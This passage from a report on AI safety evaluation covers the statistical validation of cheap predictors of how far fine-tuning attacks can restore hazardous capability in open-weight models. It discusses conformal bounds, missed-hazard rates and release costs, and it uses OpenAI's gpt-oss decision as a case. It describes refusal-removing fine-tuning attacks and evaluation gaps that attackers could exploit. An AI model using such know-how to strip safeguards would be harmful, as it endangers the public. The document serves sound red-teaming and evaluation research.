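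| GPU-hours | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, fast progress | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.297 |
| High ceiling, slow progress | 0.029 | 0.225 | 0.692 | 0.874 |

At 100 GPU-hours the difference is 0.2 percentage points, too small to detect with a test of 1,000 questions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also concludes that, in real runs, the ceiling can't be identified reliably unless training continues long enough for the curve to level off.

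The ranking of training methods can also change with compute. Khatri and colleagues, who trained models mostly on mathematics, found that some methods that lead in small runs fall behind in large ones. Their fits were more stable when they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about 900 times as many as Feng and colleagues used in their reinforcement-learning attack on Qwen-7B, which aimed at compliance. A trial as small as that attack might be very informative about refusals but almost useless for predicting how far a determined attacker could raise a difficult skill.

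Using a harmless subject for the trial adds another source of error. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Mathematics training raised the Qwen model's success rate on BoxNet, a planning task, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent. The share of BoxNet problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. An evaluator can't assume that a hazardous skill will improve as much as the harmless one used in the trial, or at all. Cheng and colleagues also found that the reliability of forecasts from early training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

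Extrapolation can work well if the runs are long enough. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and accurately predicted its course up to 100,000. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict up to 45,000. Forecasts like these would save an evaluator a half to two-thirds of the compute needed for a large reinforcement-learning attack, far less than the 99 per cent that a low-compute predictor might be expected to save.

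## Measuring a predictor's accuracy and calibration

For each model, evaluators have a prediction, s(M), and a label, L(M,b), from the attack they ran afterwards. They can compare the two in several ways, and a predictor can do very well on one measure and badly on another. In the invented example below, the danger threshold is 0.50. The error is the label minus the prediction, so a positive error means the predictor understated the danger.

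| Model | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Five common measures give these results:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank | 0.98 |
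| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs in the right order | 27 of 28 |
| Average error | Mean size of the errors, ignoring their sign | 0.18 |
| Threshold error | Share of models on the wrong side of the danger threshold | 3 of 8 |
| Interval coverage | Share of outcomes inside the predictor's stated interval, here s ± 0.15 | 2 of 8 |

The predictor ranks the models almost perfectly and puts only models 4 and 5 in the wrong order. But it understates all eight outcomes and clears three missed hazards, models 4, 5 and 6. Halving every prediction would leave both ranking measures unchanged, but the predictor would then clear all eight models. Ranking measures help a developer choose the safest of several candidate versions. To judge whether that version is safe enough to release, the developer needs to know the size and direction of the errors.

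Real predictors can also have the same correlation with actual scores but differ in accuracy. In tests by Luo and colleagues, predictions from dataset features alone and from the full TuneAhead method both had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual scores. But 49 per cent of the predictions from dataset features alone were within 3 percentage points of the actual score, compared with 95 per cent of those from the full method.

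Interval coverage tests *calibration*, which is how well stated predictions or error bounds match the observed outcomes. If the invented predictor were published with the claim that 90 per cent of outcomes would fall within 0.15 of the prediction, it would be badly calibrated, since only 25 per cent do.

### Why understatement needs its own measure

Average error counts overestimates and underestimates equally. Suppose a second predictor makes errors of the same size on the eight models but always overestimates the danger, giving 0.34 for model 1 and 1.00 for model 8. Its average error is also 0.18, but at the threshold it makes only one mistake, a false alarm on model 3, while the first predictor misses three hazards.

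Keeping the signs when averaging doesn't solve the problem, because positive and negative errors cancel. A predictor that understates half the models by 0.30 and overstates the other half by 0.30 has an average signed error of zero. Evaluators should therefore report the average understatement on its own, counting overstatements as zero:

average understatement = mean of max(0, L − s).

This is 0.18 for the first predictor and 0 for the second.

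A margin that protects against nearly all understatements has to be based on the largest past errors. Adding the average error, 0.18, to each of the first predictor's scores lifts models 5 and 6 over the threshold, but model 4 rises only to 0.48 and remains a missed hazard. Its error was larger than average, as about half of all errors will be.

### An upper bound from past errors

Conformal prediction is a method for turning past errors into such a margin. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show that it works for any predictor and any distribution of errors. A release decision needs only an upper bound, which evaluators can calculate in four steps:

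1. Fix the predictor and choose n models that played no part in building it.
2. Attack each model and record its error, e = L − s.
3. Choose the failure rate α that the bound may have, such as 0.05. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and add the k-th smallest, e₍ₖ₎, to the new model's prediction.

To see why this works, add the new model's unknown error to the n old ones. If the new model comes from the same pool as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. The bound fails only if the error lands above the k-th place, so

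P(L ≤ s + e₍ₖ₎) ≥ k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

With the eight invented models and α = 0.20, k is 9 × 0.80 = 7.2, rounded up to 8, so the margin is the largest of the eight errors, 0.25. A new model with a prediction of 0.20 gets a bound of 0.45 and stays below the threshold, while one with a prediction of 0.30 gets 0.55 and does not. For a 95 per cent bound, k would be 9, but there are only eight errors. The method then gives an infinite margin, and the evaluators can conclude only that the score will not exceed its maximum of 1.

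| Guarantee | Fewest models for a finite bound | GPU cost of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | $23,000 |
| 95% | 19 | $48,000 |
| 99% | 99 | $249,000 |

The costs are based on 20 runs of 35 H200-hours per model at $3.60 an hour, matching the mid-level attacker used as an illustration earlier. If the budget were $1 million per model, a 95 per cent bound would cost at least $19 million.

With 19 models, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the 95 per cent margin is the largest error. A single unusual model therefore determines the margin. With 39 models, the margin is the second-largest error. If evaluators also want a lower bound and divide the 5 per cent equally between the two ends, they need at least 39 models to get a finite interval.

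The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 models the evaluators might have drawn. A particular set may contain no large errors and so give a margin that is too small. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much coverage varies between sets. For 19 models and a 95 per cent bound, the chance that true coverage is below c is c¹⁹, so there is a 14 per cent chance that it is below 90 per cent. With 99 models, that chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which is far more models than anyone is likely to attack at full strength.

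Coverage is also an average over models. If nine out of ten models have no defence and the bound always holds for them, the bound can fail for every defended model and still reach 90 per cent coverage. Setting a separate bound for each group that matters fixes this, but each group then needs its own 19 models for 95 per cent coverage.

Nor does the method correct poor labels. The bound applies to the outcome that the evaluators' own attack would reach, and the true target Y* may be higher. If they have good evidence that their attack on the new model would fall short by at most ε, the bound on the target is

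s + e₍ₖ₎ + ε.

A valid bound can still be useless. Even a predictor that outputs random numbers gets a correct margin, but that margin is so large that nearly every model exceeds the threshold. Evaluators should therefore report the margin's size alongside its coverage.

### When the new model does not resemble the old ones

The proof assumes the errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the old errors and the new one is equally likely. Developers will often break this assumption, because they want predictions for models that are new in some way.

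A predictor can fail on a new model family if it relies on a pattern that only the old families share. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives an example from ordinary benchmarking, where the aim is to rank models using a small selection of test questions. The researchers chose the questions using 14 OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models, then ranked three models from the Mistral, Qwen and Nova families. The fixed selection ranked them perfectly on five of nine measures. On the two measures for TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, it put them in "roughly reverse order", with no sign of the failure in its output. However, three models form only three pairs, and typically two of those pairs were wrong on the TruthfulQA measures. The example therefore shows that silent failure can happen, but not how often.

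Larger models can produce outcomes beyond any in the validation set. Hossain and colleagues ran a single LoRA attack with 30 trials on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and it reached 0.93, higher than the worst case for any undefended 7- or 8-billion-parameter model in their main experiment. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83 under harmful LoRA. If a predictor doesn't account for a larger model's extra knowledge, its errors will grow with model size.

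A new defence can change how a predictor's scores relate to recovery after an attack. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower their J-Access scores, the scores fell but recovery rose. A predictor's past errors on ordinary unlearned models may therefore be a poor guide to its errors on models trained to lower its scores.

A new attack makes all the old labels out of date at once. Suppose someone finds a method that raises every outcome in the invented table by 0.10. All eight errors also rise by 0.10, and six of them now exceed the old margin of 0.25. The bound was meant to hold for at least 80 per cent of models, but it would hold for only 25 per cent.

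Evaluators can partly correct for such changes by giving more weight to past models that resemble the new one, an approach that *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) develops. If each past model gets a weight between 0 and 1, the weights must add up to at least 19 for a finite 95 per cent bound, so 38 models with a weight of 0.5 each would be just enough. Weighting can't help if the new model resembles none of the old ones.

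### Holding out whole groups

Evaluators usually test a predictor by dividing the models at random, building the predictor on one part and testing it on the other. Both parts then contain closely related models, so the test measures how well the predictor works on similar models. To measure how well it works on a new family, evaluators have to remove a whole family, build the predictor and calculate its margin from the remaining models, and then predict the outcomes for the removed ones. They repeat this for each family.

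The same procedure works for other kinds of change. Evaluators can simulate a new defence by leaving out all models with one defence or unlearning method, and an increase in scale by leaving out the largest models. To simulate a new attack, they can build the predictor using labels from one kind of attack, such as LoRA, and test it on labels from another, such as reinforcement learning.

Studies of ordinary benchmarks suggest that the loss of accuracy on unseen model families varies widely. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used models' scores on five tests to estimate their scores on the others. Its predictions were mostly less accurate for a family left out of the data than for models held out at random. On a collection of tests for text-search models, the method explained 87 per cent of the variation in scores for one unseen family but only 32 per cent for another, a difference that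 an average over families would hide.

*ModelLens* (2026), which recommends models for a given task, reports a more encouraging result. Its ranking quality stayed within 5 percentage points after the researchers removed every modern family from the training data. This result covers only which models rank near the top. A predictor could preserve that order and still understate every score, so held-out tests also need to measure error. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports two measures of error and two of ranking for five held-out families.

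Angelopoulos and Bates recommend reporting the lowest coverage in any group. With small groups, some low figures will be due to chance. If a bound has true coverage of 95 per cent and is tested on six families of five models each, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one family will contain a failure, which brings its coverage down to 80 per cent or less. A single failure is therefore weak evidence against the bound, but several in the same family suggest that the bound does not transfer to that family.

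### Faults in small validation sets

#### Related checkpoints

Snapshots from one training run, or fine-tuned versions of one base model, tend to have similar errors. Counting them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the standard correction, in its case for related test prompts:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

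where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. Che and colleagues' validation set included 64 snapshots from eight unlearning methods, eight from each. If errors within a method had a correlation of 0.5, the 64 snapshots would be worth about 14 independent models.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) found a more extreme case among 17 models that answer questions about images. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them, making the 17 models statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Some of that overlap is presumably because some questions are hard for every model, so a predictor's errors may overlap less.

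Conformal bounds need a different correction. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) shows that the ordinary method does not guarantee coverage when the data come in groups and the new case belongs to a new group. The corrected method gives each of the K groups a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its members, and assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinite error. The margin is the smallest error at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α. If the groups are model families, a finite 95 per cent bound therefore needs at least 19 families, however many checkpoints each one has.

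The correction for grouping can be large. If 64 snapshots are treated as independent, the margin for 95 per cent coverage is the 62nd smallest error. If they come from eight groups of eight, each snapshot has a weight of 1/72, so the same margin guarantees only 62/72, or 86 per cent. No finite margin from eight groups can guarantee more than 89 per cent.

A simpler remedy, from *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018), is to draw one member of each group at random and apply the ordinary rule. This discards most of the data, and another draw may give a different margin. The paper also combines many draws, which lowers the guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, although coverage in practice stays close to 1 − α. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the method of Lee, Barber and Willett to use results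 from any attacks the evaluators have already run on a few members of the new family.

All these corrections require evaluators to know which models are related, and they can't reliably tell this from names. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* sorted models into families by name, so fine-tuned versions with uninformative names stayed in the training data and made transfer look easier than it was. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives tests that use the weights to check whether two models have a common origin. The tests showed, for example, that the leaked Mistral model Miqu-70B was not independent of Llama 2-70B.

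#### Differences between methods

A correlation across all models can arise entirely from differences between groups. Suppose three models unlearned with one method have predictions of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 and outcomes of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Three models unlearned with another method have predictions of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 and outcomes of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The rank correlation over all six is +0.54, even though the predictor ranks the models within each method in exactly the reverse order. The predictor correctly identifies the weaker method, but a developer using it to choose between versions made with the same method would pick the worst one.

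The remedy is to calculate the correlation within each method and then combine the results. J-Access passed this test, since its correlation with recovery was higher within methods than across all models. A shuffling test can show whether such a correlation might be due to chance. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) first shuffles values across all models and then only within families. If the real correlation exceeds nearly all those from the within-family shuffles, differences between families can't explain it.

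#### Outcomes too alike to rank

Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90 in TamperBench. Someone who guessed 0.88 for every one of them, without measuring anything, would be off by at most about 0.02. Evaluators should therefore compare a predictor's average error with that of a constant guess.

Random variation between attacks can reverse the ranking of models with similar scores. If repeated attacks on the same model vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, two models with true scores of 0.86 and 0.90 will be ranked in the wrong order about 17 per cent of the time. Even a perfect predictor would seem to get about 17 per cent of these comparisons wrong. Zeng and colleagues found accuracy near chance for the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences.

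Evaluators can repeat some attacks to measure this noise, then count two models as tied if their outcomes differ by no more than the noise. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* reports a tie whenever confidence in a pair's order is below 95 per cent. This method ordered 99 per cent of the remaining pairs correctly, but it called 51 per cent of pairs ties, compared with 26 per cent under full testing. The validation set should include models with low, middling and high outcomes, especially models near the danger threshold.

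#### Runs stopped before recovery

If the outcome is the number of steps to a threshold, some models will not reach it before the attack ends. Suppose five models face attacks of up to 500 steps. Three cross the threshold after 40, 120 and 300 steps, and the other two do not cross it within 500 steps. Leaving those two out removes the most resistant models. Recording them as 500 treats them as equally resistant, although one might have crossed at step 510 and the other only after another 10,000 steps.

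The correct record for each unfinished run is "more than 500". Evaluators can then calculate pairwise accuracy from the nine out of ten pairs whose order they know. They can't order the tenth pair, the two unfinished runs, without extending them. Song and colleagues' correlation of −0.70 between J-Access and steps to recovery comes from runs with such a limit, so it is weak evidence about differences between models that outlasted the attack.

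If a fine-tuning run stops while the model is still becoming more harmful, the model's label will be too low, and so will the error used to compute the conformal bound. Evaluators should extend any run whose score is still rising, or state that the bound applies only to attacks of the length tested.

#### Labels that are too low

Statistical corrections cannot make up for a weak attack. A predictor that matched the weakened attack's result for the Booster-defended Qwen3-8B in TamperBench would seem to have no error, although the full attack did far more damage. Enough labels from weakened attacks would produce a narrow but misleading bound.

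To detect this, evaluators can re-attack a random sample of the validation models with a larger search or a different team. If any score rises by more than the tolerance ε, they need to find out which other models the stronger attack affects and replace those labels. If none of ten re-attacked models gains more than ε, up to 26 per cent of the validation models could still gain that much, at 95 per cent confidence. With 30 re-attacked models, the limit falls to about 10 per cent.

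### A validation protocol

The order of the work matters, because evaluators who have seen the results can choose a threshold, a measure or a set of models that makes the predictor look good. Song and colleagues fixed their attack rules and success criteria in advance. A full validation would extend this to every choice that affects the result:

1. Fix the attack budget, the outcome, the utility constraint and the danger threshold. Choose the accuracy measures and the level of the bound.
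2. Choose the models and trace their origins. Include different families, sizes and defences, with at least 19 independent families for a 95 per cent bound, not counting any used to build the predictor.
3. Freeze the predictor. Record its prediction for every model before the attacks begin.
4. Check the attack on a model with a known hidden capability, and fix any weakness before using it on the validation set.
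5. Attack flagged, cleared and borderline models with the same effort. Keep the predictions from the attackers.
6. Attack a random sample again with a stronger search, and correct the labels if necessary.
7. Calculate the measures for all models, within each family and method, and with whole groups left out. Report missed hazards and false alarms separately.
8. Publish every prediction and label, including failed attacks and unfinished runs.
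9. Repeat the relevant tests when a new family, scale, defence or attack appears.

The fifth step is the easiest to neglect. Evaluators with little money may want to attack only the flagged models, since these seem the most dangerous. That would reveal false alarms but not missed hazards, which are all among the cleared models. Attackers who know the predictions may also try harder on flagged models and give up sooner on cleared ones, which would make the labels agree more with the predictor.

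If attacking every model is impractical, evaluators can attack a random sample from each category and scale up the results. Suppose a predictor classifies 30 models as safe, and evaluators attack ten of them at random and find that one exceeds the threshold. The best estimate is that the predictor missed three hazardous models, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 to 11. Extra attacks on borderline models help to show how well the predictor works near the threshold, but only more attacks on models classified as safe will narrow that interval.

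## How much prediction error a release decision can tolerate

Evaluators can estimate how often a predictor misses a hazard by running full fine-tuning attacks on a sample of the models it cleared. A developer then has to decide whether that rate is low enough to release the next cleared model without attacking it, which depends on how serious the consequences of each kind of error would be.

### What the two errors cost

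A missed hazard in an open-weight release is permanent, because the developer can't take back the weights.

The cost of a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. A full attack costs money and delays the release, but withholding the model without attacking it usually costs far more. Suppose a release is worth $50 million, a full attack costs $2 million, and nine out of ten flags are false. Withholding a flagged model then wastes $45 million on average, so it makes sense to run the attack first.

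The loss from a missed hazard is harder to estimate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A dangerous release makes such a disaster more likely but not certain. If it raises the chance of a $200 billion disaster by five percentage points, the expected loss is $10 billion.

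### When to skip the full attack

Let p be the chance that a cleared model is dangerous, L the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model, minus the benefits of release, and C the cost of a full attack, including delay. Assume for now that a full attack identifies every dangerous model and that the developer then withholds it.

Releasing the cleared model without an attack has an expected cost of p × L. Attacking it first costs C. The developer should therefore skip the attack only if

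p × L < C, or equivalently p < C / L.

If we use invented figures of $2 million for the attack cost and $10 billion for the loss, the highest tolerable p is 0.0002, which means the predictor may be wrong about at most one in 5,000 of the models it clears. The table shows how this limit changes with the attack cost and the loss.

| Expected loss from a missed hazard | Attack costs $200,000 | Attack costs $2 million | Attack costs $20 million |
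|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| $1 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 0.02% |

The acceptable chance of missing a hazard depends on whose losses the developer counts, and most victims of a disaster would be outsiders. A developer that counts only the damages it expects to pay, at most $100 million, would accept a 2 per cent chance. Counting the full $10 billion loss would lower that limit to 0.02 per cent.

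Real attacks also miss some hazards. If a full attack finds only a share q of them, it prevents only that share of the expected loss, and the rule becomes q × p × L < C. With q = 0.5, the tolerable rate doubles to 0.04 per cent because the attack prevents half as much loss, not because the model is safer. The other half of the expected loss remains even if the developer pays for the attack.

The rule also treats a guaranteed loss of $2 million as equal to a 1-in-5,000 chance of losing $10 billion. People who especially want to avoid disasters would set a lower limit. If developers cleared 1,000 models at exactly the tolerable rate of missed hazards, they would have about an 18 per cent chance of missing at least one.

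In the rule, p is the share of *cleared* models that are hazardous. It is easy to confuse this with the share of hazardous models that a predictor misses, which researchers often report. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are hazardous, and a predictor clears 5 of them along with 760 of the 950 safe models. The predictor misses 10 per cent of the hazardous models, but only 5 of the 765 cleared models are hazardous, so p is about 0.65 per cent.

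Releasing a model that the predictor has cleared still has an expected cost of about $65 million, far more than the $2 million cost of a full fine-tuning attack. To reduce p, the probability that a cleared model is hazardous, to 0.02 per cent without raising more false alarms, the predictor would have to catch 99.7 per cent of hazardous models.

### What thirty clean results show

Suppose evaluators draw 30 cleared models independently at random, attack them all and find no hazards. If the true rate of missed hazards is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

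p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

A predictor that makes no errors on 30 models could therefore still have a true error rate of about 9.5 per cent, roughly 475 times the tolerable rate in the example.

| Cleared models attacked, with no misses | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Cost at $2 million per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | $60 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | $200 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | $2 billion |
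| 15,000 | 0.02% | $30 billion |

Showing by counting misses alone that the miss rate is no higher than 0.02 per cent would take about 15,000 models with no misses, or about 23,700 with one. TamperBench covered 21 models. The fine-tuning attacks would cost three times as much as the $10 billion loss they were meant to prevent, although many developers could share the results.

The predictor still falls short if evaluators use their best estimate of the miss rate, as the rule requires, instead of the highest plausible rate. If they start by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, their average estimate after 30 clean results is 1/32, or 3.1 per cent. They would need about 5,000 clean results to bring it down to 0.02 per cent. A different starting assumption would change these numbers, and evaluators would need less data if they already had good reason, from evidence other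 than the 30 attacks, to expect very few misses.

### Other grounds for clearing a model

A developer might clear a model because its prediction is far below the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the predictor's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Only 0.02 per cent of predictions would then be too low by more than about 0.18, or 3.54 standard deviations, so the developer could clear any model with a prediction below 0.32.

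This calculation depends on how often errors far larger than any the evaluators have observed occur. If large errors are more common, as in a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the necessary margin is about 0.51. That exceeds the threshold, so no prediction would be low enough. Thirty past errors are often too few to distinguish the two distributions. Conformal bounds don't assume a particular shape for the distribution, but with 30 models they can't guarantee a failure rate below 1/31, or 3.2 per cent.

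A margin is more convincing if there is a reason the attack can't cross it. For example, if danger is measured as compliance multiplied by accuracy on hazardous questions, it can't exceed the accuracy. An attack that only removes refusals leaves accuracy about the same, so it can't bring a model with an accuracy of 0.40 to a danger threshold of 0.60. This argument fails if the attacker can teach the model new material or let it look up the answers.

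Knowing that hazardous models are rare can also make a predictor's errors tolerable. The predictor in the earlier example catches 90 per cent of hazards and wrongly flags 20 per cent of safe models. If only one model in 1,000 of a certain kind is hazardous, the predictor misses one hazard per 8,000 models it clears, which is within the tolerable limit. But confirming the 1-in-1,000 rate directly would take about 3,000 attacks, so developers usually have to argue that the model is similar to one they have already tested.

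Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one it has already found to be below its "High" level, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The release of gpt-oss-20b also relied on similarity to a tested model, because Wallace and colleagues attacked only the larger gpt-oss-120b, which they considered more capable. It is reasonable to expect a smaller model with similar training to be less dangerous, but the inference is weaker if the two models differ in their safety training or data.

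Safeguards outside the model can lower L. If a developer keeps the weights private and its monitoring would limit the expected loss to $50 million, the tolerable rate rises to 4 per cent, and 74 clean results would be enough to show it. An open-weight developer can't rely on such safeguards, but it could offer the model through its own servers during a full attack and publish the weights afterwards, so that the attack delays only the release of the weights.

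### Three uses of a predictor

How much error is acceptable also depends on what the developer does with the prediction.

| Use | Effect of a missed hazard | Effect of a false alarm | Tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which models to attack first | The team attacks the dangerous model later | The team attacks a safe model sooner | Large, if the ranking is better than chance |
| Triggering extra full attacks | The model gets only the attacks already planned | One unnecessary attack | Many false alarms, and some misses if planned attacks continue |
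| Replacing the full attack | The developer may release a dangerous model | A full attack, or a withheld model | At most 0.02% of cleared models hazardous, in the example |

Suppose a team plans to attack ten versions of a model, one of which is dangerous, and each attack takes a week. In random order, the team will find the dangerous version after 5.5 weeks on average. If a predictor reliably places it in the top three, the average falls to two weeks. The predictor can understate every score and still be useful, because the team uses only the ranking. But the team must eventually attack all ten. If it runs out of money after the fifth, it is relying on the predictor alone for the other five.

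A predictor can also trigger full attacks that the developer had not planned, such as on a minor update between two major releases. With the invented costs, an extra attack is worthwhile if more than one flag in 5,000 is correct. Developers should therefore set the trigger well below the danger threshold and accept many false alarms. The number of full attacks their staff can run will probably limit how low they can set it.

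The *Preparedness Framework* has a similar two-stage process for testing capabilities. Automated "scalable evaluations" come first, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may then request a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. If the automated scores stay below set levels, the group may also conclude that no further action is necessary, in which case the automated tests replace the more resource-intensive deep dive. OpenAI rightly says that periodic deep dives should check whether the automated tests are still valid.

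#### Should a predictor replace the attack?

The best argument for replacing full attacks with a predictor is that most developers don't run full attacks anyway. If 50 out of 1,000 models are hazardous and nobody tests them, all 50 reach the public. A predictor that catches 90 per cent of them would cut this to five if developers acted on its warnings, which would be a large improvement even though the predictor's error rate is far above the tolerable limit.

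A cheap test would also help small developers whose release is worth less than a full attack costs. Full attacks aren't perfect, so some of the money saved on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous could pay for stronger attacks on the rest.

But these arguments only show that a predictor is better than no test, not that a developer able to run a full attack should skip it. A predictor may leave such a developer worse off if a low score leads the developer to cancel an attack that would have found a hazard.

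Replacing attacks with the predictor also makes errors harder to discover, because a developer that stops attacking cleared models gets no new labels that could reveal missed hazards. If many developers rely on the same predictor, one blind spot could affect all their releases. They would also have an incentive to choose or train models that score well on it, which backfired in the experiment with J-Access.

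Replacing full fine-tuning attacks with a predictor is harder to justify for a frontier open-weight model. The possible loss is very large, the developer can't undo the release, and the developer can't establish a low enough error rate with any realistic validation set. Replacement is easier to defend for a small model with a clear limit on its dangerous knowledge, or for a model the developer can still withdraw. Even then, the developer should run full attacks on a random sample of cleared models to check that the predictor still works.

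### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss with a full fine-tuning attack rather than a predictor, but the case shows how developers turn attack results into a release decision. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI asks whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

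The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, judged the model to be below "High" in both fields. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

The biology results were mixed. Every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40 per cent on a virology test. On questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63 per cent, but none beat the 80 per cent scored by taking the experts' most common answers. The models did worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures. They all scored below the median expert's 42 per cent on published procedures, and below the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4 per cent, which OpenAI used as its indicative threshold, on unpublished ones.

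The conclusion therefore depended heavily on the tests of laboratory procedures. OpenAI had asked the evaluation organisation METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. One of the reviewers' recommendations was to remove the test on published procedures from the criteria, because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

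The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of which they marked as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the highly urgent ones. It added training data on finding errors in procedures, created the test on unpublished procedures and updated the virology test. It declined to rerun every evaluation with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little further gain. These changes made the attack more credible, but the model card gives no probability that the group's conclusion was wrong.

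#### The comparison with existing models

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models' capabilities, because on most biology tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights.

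OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which generally did worse. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while the testing was under way, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had made its decision before those two models came out, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

Under the cost rule, such a comparison lowers L. If attackers could already do 95 per cent of the expected damage with another model, the release adds only $500 million of the $10 billion, and the tolerable rate rises from 0.02 per cent to 0.4 per cent. This reasoning is sound if the estimate is right, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their comparison.

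The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival models, but they argue that most differences in the test conditions favoured gpt-oss, so a rival's higher score is stronger evidence that it is more capable. Some confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, however, so many small differences between models meant little. The scores also don't measure some things that matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it invents facts.

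The most serious objection is Wallace and colleagues' warning that a series of model releases could push open-weight capabilities to a dangerous level without any single large step. Suppose the danger threshold is 0.60 and the best open-weight model scores 0.40 after an attack. If each new release adds 0.03, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the seventh release reaches 0.61.

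To prevent this, developers need to apply the danger threshold to the model's own score, regardless of what other models are available. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, since its advisory group judged the model to be below "High" before considering rival models. The comparison with rivals added support for the release, but it would have been a much weaker argument if gpt-oss had crossed the threshold.

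### What current frameworks require

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states what chance of a missed hazard it would accept.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework calls for tests that approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of the model. These tests should use a version that almost never refuses, the best available tools and, if OpenAI plans to release the weights, fine-tuning. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. The framework also calls for evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few missed hazards, but gives no figure for either.

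*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework's safeguards commit OpenAI to little because the company doesn't say how sure it must be that they work.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This approach requires developers to show that a model is safe, but they still have to decide what counts as ruling out a danger.

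The EU code, published in July 2025, asks developers to match the methods that realistic misusers could use to bring out a model's capabilities, and names fine-tuning as one of them. It also requires a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment, but lets developers set its size.

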